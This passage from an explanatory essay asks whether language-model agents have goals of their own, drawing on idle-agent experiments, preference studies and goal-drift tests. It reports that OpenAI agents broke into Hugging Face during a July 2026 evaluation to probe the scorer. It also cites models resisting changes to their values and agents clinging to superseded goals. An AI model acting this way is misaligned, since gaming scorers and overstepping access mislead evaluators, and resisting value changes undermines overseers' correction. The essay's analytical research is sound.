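- In seven runs, they wrote philosophically about their own nature. These included every run with Claude Opus 4.1.

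One o3 agent began by studying how ants find routes and went on to propose a new algorithm, although nobody had asked for one or mentioned ants. Ant-inspired algorithms usually reinforce good routes with a digital equivalent of a scent trail. The agent proposed adding a second scent to mark bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, but it found four mistakes by going through the code step by step.

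The agent clearly chose this project, but it may still have had an assigned goal. In the prompt, Szeider described it as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. Exploration was therefore an adopted goal, and the ant project was one way to pursue it. Voyager was in a similar position when it chose what to make in Minecraft. The operator sometimes gave Szeider's agents more direction, such as by telling a Gemini agent that the purpose was to see what emerged when it could investigate freely.

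Training probably explains why the models chose such different activities. Szeider suggests that GPT-5 and o3 are strongly biased towards completing tasks. He considers training on human writing the most plausible explanation for the behaviour in general. Many people have written about what a machine might think if left to itself, so a model could produce such thoughts by imitation.

A habit from training could still count as a motivation in Luck and d'Inverno's sense, because a tendency to make things isn't a state of affairs to reach and can give rise to one project after another. But motivations in their sense also determine what an agent gives up when it can't do everything, and Szeider's agents rarely had to give up anything. A better test would offer an agent that tends to choose projects an easy way to satisfy the prompt without one, then increase what it must give up to pursue the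 project. The test would also vary the prompt's wording. If the same model philosophised when the prompt called it "idle" but built things when the prompt called it "free", the wording would explain more than any standing preference.

The similarity between a model's three runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Szeider used settings that made the models' responses vary little. But Grok 4 had the least random setting possible and still produced one run in each group.

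None of the agents asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after the session ended. They had few ways to keep themselves running, but they could easily have asked the operator for more abilities or a longer session. This is some evidence against the idea that a language model with no task will automatically try to gain power or preserve itself, though the test was limited to ten cycles and two kinds of tools.

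### Consistent preferences

An agent's preferences could show what it would pursue if it had the choice. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), examined whether language models' preferences between outcomes fit together. They used a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average value and allows for some variation around it. The probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is then

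P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where μ is an outcome's average value, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

For example, suppose that outcomes A, B and C have average values of 1, 0.4 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that a language model will choose A over B about 73 per cent of the time, B over C about 66 per cent, and A over C about 84 per cent. If its choices are close to these percentages, its preferences are consistent. If it usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of values can fit all three preferences.

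Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted such values better. They conclude that language models form coherent value systems and suggest that these are "genuine internal utilities". *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) accepts this finding and builds on their method to study models' preferences about education. It also describes the more sceptical assumption that a model's answers merely reflect biases in its training data.

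Consistency is good evidence that a model's choices aren't random, but it doesn't show where the preferences came from. People's preferences are fairly consistent, and a larger model may be better at imitating a consistent person. Developers also train models to give answers that people approve of. The same problem arose with the two clean-up programs that behaved identically.

Choosing an outcome in reply to a question is also different from trying to bring it about. By Luck and d'Inverno's definition, a preference is a motivation only if it can lead an agent to take up goals. Researchers would learn more by combining the two kinds of experiment. They could infer a model's preferences from its answers, leave it without a task as Szeider did, and check whether the preferences predict its projects. If a model's answers favor cleaner rivers over faster computers, but it spends every free session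 designing faster computers, its answers are poor evidence of its goals.

### Whether agents use the abilities they have

Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), tested whether a model fully uses its abilities when someone gives it a goal. They distinguish between a model that fails a task because it lacks the ability and one that has the ability but doesn't use it.

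An invented example shows the idea. A model has to find the heaviest of several boxes by weighing each one repeatedly on an unreliable scale. Separate tests show that it can weigh boxes and average the results, and that a model using both skills properly would succeed 90 per cent of the time. Guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. If the model actually succeeds 60 per cent of the time, we could score its goal-directedness as

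(60 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.625.

A model that could succeed only 60 per cent of the time even with full effort would score 1 for the same result.

Everitt and colleagues evaluated models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most weren't fully goal-directed. They describe the shortfall as unwillingness to use a capability. The model might prefer to do something else, but the shortfall could also have more ordinary causes. A model asked to weigh boxes, for example, might weigh each one only once because training rewarded short answers, or because it misread how much accuracy the user wanted.

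*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail tests like these because it lacks the ability, even if it is trying as hard as it can. The researchers first tested their agent's abilities, then varied its surroundings and gave it tasks with several goals. Changes that left a task equally difficult made little difference, and the agent handled subgoals well. But irrelevant features that looked like goals could distract it, which resembles pattern-matching more than a considered change of mind.

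They also used *probes*, simple programs for reading particular information from the numbers inside a model as it works. A probe might detect the location of the agent's goal before the agent has written anything. This would help to distinguish a goal that guides the agent's behaviour from one that an observer merely finds convenient for describing it. It wouldn't reveal whose goal it was, because a model must also represent a user's instruction internally in order to follow it.

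### The July 2026 incident

During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to be aiming mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Nobody had assigned the agents this aim, but it may have been a subgoal of doing well in the evaluation rather than a goal of their own, just as a student might try to find out how an examiner awards marks. A subgoal can defeat the purpose of the goal it serves. The evaluators wanted to learn what the agents could do, and an agent that succeeds by exploiting the scorer makes the result less informative.

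Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests a test in which researchers make it clear to the agents that understanding the scorer will no longer affect their results. If the agents then stopped trying to understand it, that aim was probably a means to a better score.

If the agents kept investigating, training might have given them a habit of studying scorers, since language models often learn from automatic scores, or understanding the scorer might have become a goal in itself. A habit should weaken in an unfamiliar setting that lacks the usual cues, while an agent with a lasting goal should find other ways to reach it. The finding fits all three explanations, but the subgoal explanation requires the fewest extra assumptions.

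How developers can prevent a repeat depends on whether the behaviour was a subgoal, a habit or an end. If it was a subgoal, they could start by changing the task or the rules about acceptable means, but if it was a habit or an end, the same behaviour could appear in tasks where nobody had thought to prohibit it.

### Whether agents revise their own goals

In *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (January 2026), Haidemariam makes the much stronger claim that agentic AI can represent, evaluate and revise its own goals, whereas earlier AI optimised objectives that people supplied. Haidemariam calls this capacity "synthetic teleology" and says that it doesn't require consciousness. Haidemariam also proposes measures of purposiveness, such as how well a system recovers when its activity is disrupted. The journal classifies the article as "Hypothesis and Theory".

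The claim is plausible for plans and subgoals. The research agent changes its plan when a file is damaged. The o3 agent evaluated what it was doing, noticed a weakness in existing algorithms, and therefore switched from studying ants to designing an algorithm. But it was still exploring, which was the task in its prompt.

The drift experiments come closer to showing a change in a top-level goal, but there is little sign that the agents evaluated the old goal and decided against it. Some agents still stated the right goal while their investments served the wrong one. When the researchers revised the goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. Haidemariam's account would need an agent that changed its goal because it had found something wrong with the old one, and that kept the new goal when the surrounding text favored the old one.

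Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in prompts and leave open whether models also have goals from training. They cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. This is better evidence than drift that a model can have something like a standing goal that its current user didn't supply. The designer-origin objection could still apply, since developers train models to have certain values. A model that protects its values is also doing roughly the opposite of revising them.

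### What is left when the session ends

When the user's report is finished and the session closes, the model's weights, the running process, the stored memory and any scheduled job may each remain or stop independently.

The *weights* are the numbers that training produced. They don't change when the session ends, and they may also be in use for thousands of other people's requests. They don't contain this user's request, so in Luck and d'Inverno's framework they look like a neutral object with respect to the report. However, if the tendencies that training left in them count as motivations, the weights could resemble the idle factory robot, which has no current goal but could take one up.

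It seems more natural to say this of the weights together with a computer that can run them, because a file of numbers can't take up anything by itself.

The *running process* is the best candidate for an agent during the session. It receives the request, calls the tools and adjusts to what they return. Franklin and Graesser's definition fits it well, because its actions affect what it senses next. When the process stops, it no longer senses or acts, so by their definition the agent no longer exists.

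The *stored memory* may include the user's question, the plan and notes about what to do next. These notes have no effect until something reads them, but they can carry a goal from one model to another. When Qwen3-235B took over GPT-4o mini's history, it continued the investments recorded there. GPT-5.1 received the same kind of history but returned to the goal in the system prompt. Which goal carries over therefore depends on both the record and the model that reads it.

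Szeider's experiment included a similar handover. After the tenth cycle, each of the six models received the histories of all 18 runs and rated, on a ten-point scale, how much experience "it" had. Ratings of the same history ranged from 1 to 9. The new model received the old one's memories but not its way of interpreting them, so shared memory isn't enough to make two models the same agent.

A *scheduled job* might start a new session every Monday to update the report, and nothing needs to run in between. Each session ends, as a run of the payroll program does, but the scheduler, the memory and the model together act over months. If the user loses interest and forgets to cancel the job, the reports will keep arriving, just as xbiff's icon kept changing in the empty office. Luck and d'Inverno's cup examples imply that the system is then an object again, while Franklin and Graesser would still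 call it an agent.

Someone can stop the reports by cancelling the job, without changing the model's weights, but editing the instructions may not be enough to make the agent do something else on Mondays. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt but left the earlier history in place, two of their models kept pursuing the old goal. It would be safer to clear the old history as well, or at least to check what the agent does the following Monday.
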